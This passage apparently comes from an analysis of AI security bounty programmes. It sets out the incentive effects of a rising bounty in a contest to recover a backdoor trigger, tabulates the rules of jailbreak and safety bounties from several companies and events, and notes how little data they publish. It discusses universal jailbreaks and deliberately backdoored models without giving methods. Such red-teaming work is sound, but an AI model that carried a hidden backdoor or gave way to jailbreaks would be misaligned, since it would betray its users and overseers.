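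The advantage of a rising bounty is that the principal, who doesn't know what a search costs, may find somebody willing to do the work for less than the maximum. An auditor whose search costs $5,000 could at least break even from 17 July, when the bounty was $6,400. Smaller increases keep most of this advantage and give auditors less reason to wait. If the bounty grew by 10% a day, waiting would be worthwhile only when the daily risk of losing it was below about 9%. But the bounty would take 66 days to rise from $100 to $51,200, instead of nine.

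Late answers harmed nobody in this contest because the organisers had built the models for it, but when auditors test a model in use, each day of delay leaves its users exposed. When OpenAI last raised its security rewards, it applied the new ranges to reports it hadn't yet paid for and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. If researchers expect the same treatment next time, those who think an increase is coming soon have little reason to hold back a report.

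### How the rules compare

| Programme | Who may enter | What it pays | Who gets paid | Money entrants stake | How it checks results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Anyone | Up to $7,500 | Each accepted finding | None | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI biological bounty | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak, with smaller awards for partial success | None | Fixed set of questions |
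| Anthropic model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Each novel universal jailbreak | None | Fixed questions and an internal rubric |
| Google AI bounty | Anyone | Up to $30,000 with bonuses | Each accepted finding | None | Reward panel |
| Anthropic's 2025 contest | Anyone | $55,000 in total | Four teams | None | Eight set levels |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest | Anyone | $500,000 in total | Ten teams | None | Panel of judges |
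| DEF CON event, 2024 | Event participants | $7,400 in total | Each accepted finding, plus a bonus | None | Panel of judges |
| Trishool | Not stated | Not stated | Highest score in each round | Not stated | Judge model |
| Backdoor challenge | Anyone | Up to $51,200 | Whoever recovers the trigger | None | Running the model |

None of these programmes seems to use wagers, and none of the three companies seems to charge a deposit. The programmes rely on vetting, discretion and demands for reproducible evidence. Vetting keeps out most worthless reports but also excludes people who have no track record yet.

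The companies publish much more about what they offer than what they receive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google had paid over $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025, but does not give the number of findings. None of the three companies seems to publish regular figures on how many AI reports it rejects, how many are duplicates, or how long auditors spend searching. Six rewards from OpenAI's safety bounty would suggest that it needs more entrants if it had received twenty reports, but that many reports were worthless or the judge was very strict if it had received five thousand. An independent check of a sample of the rejected reports could show whether they were worthless or judged too strictly.
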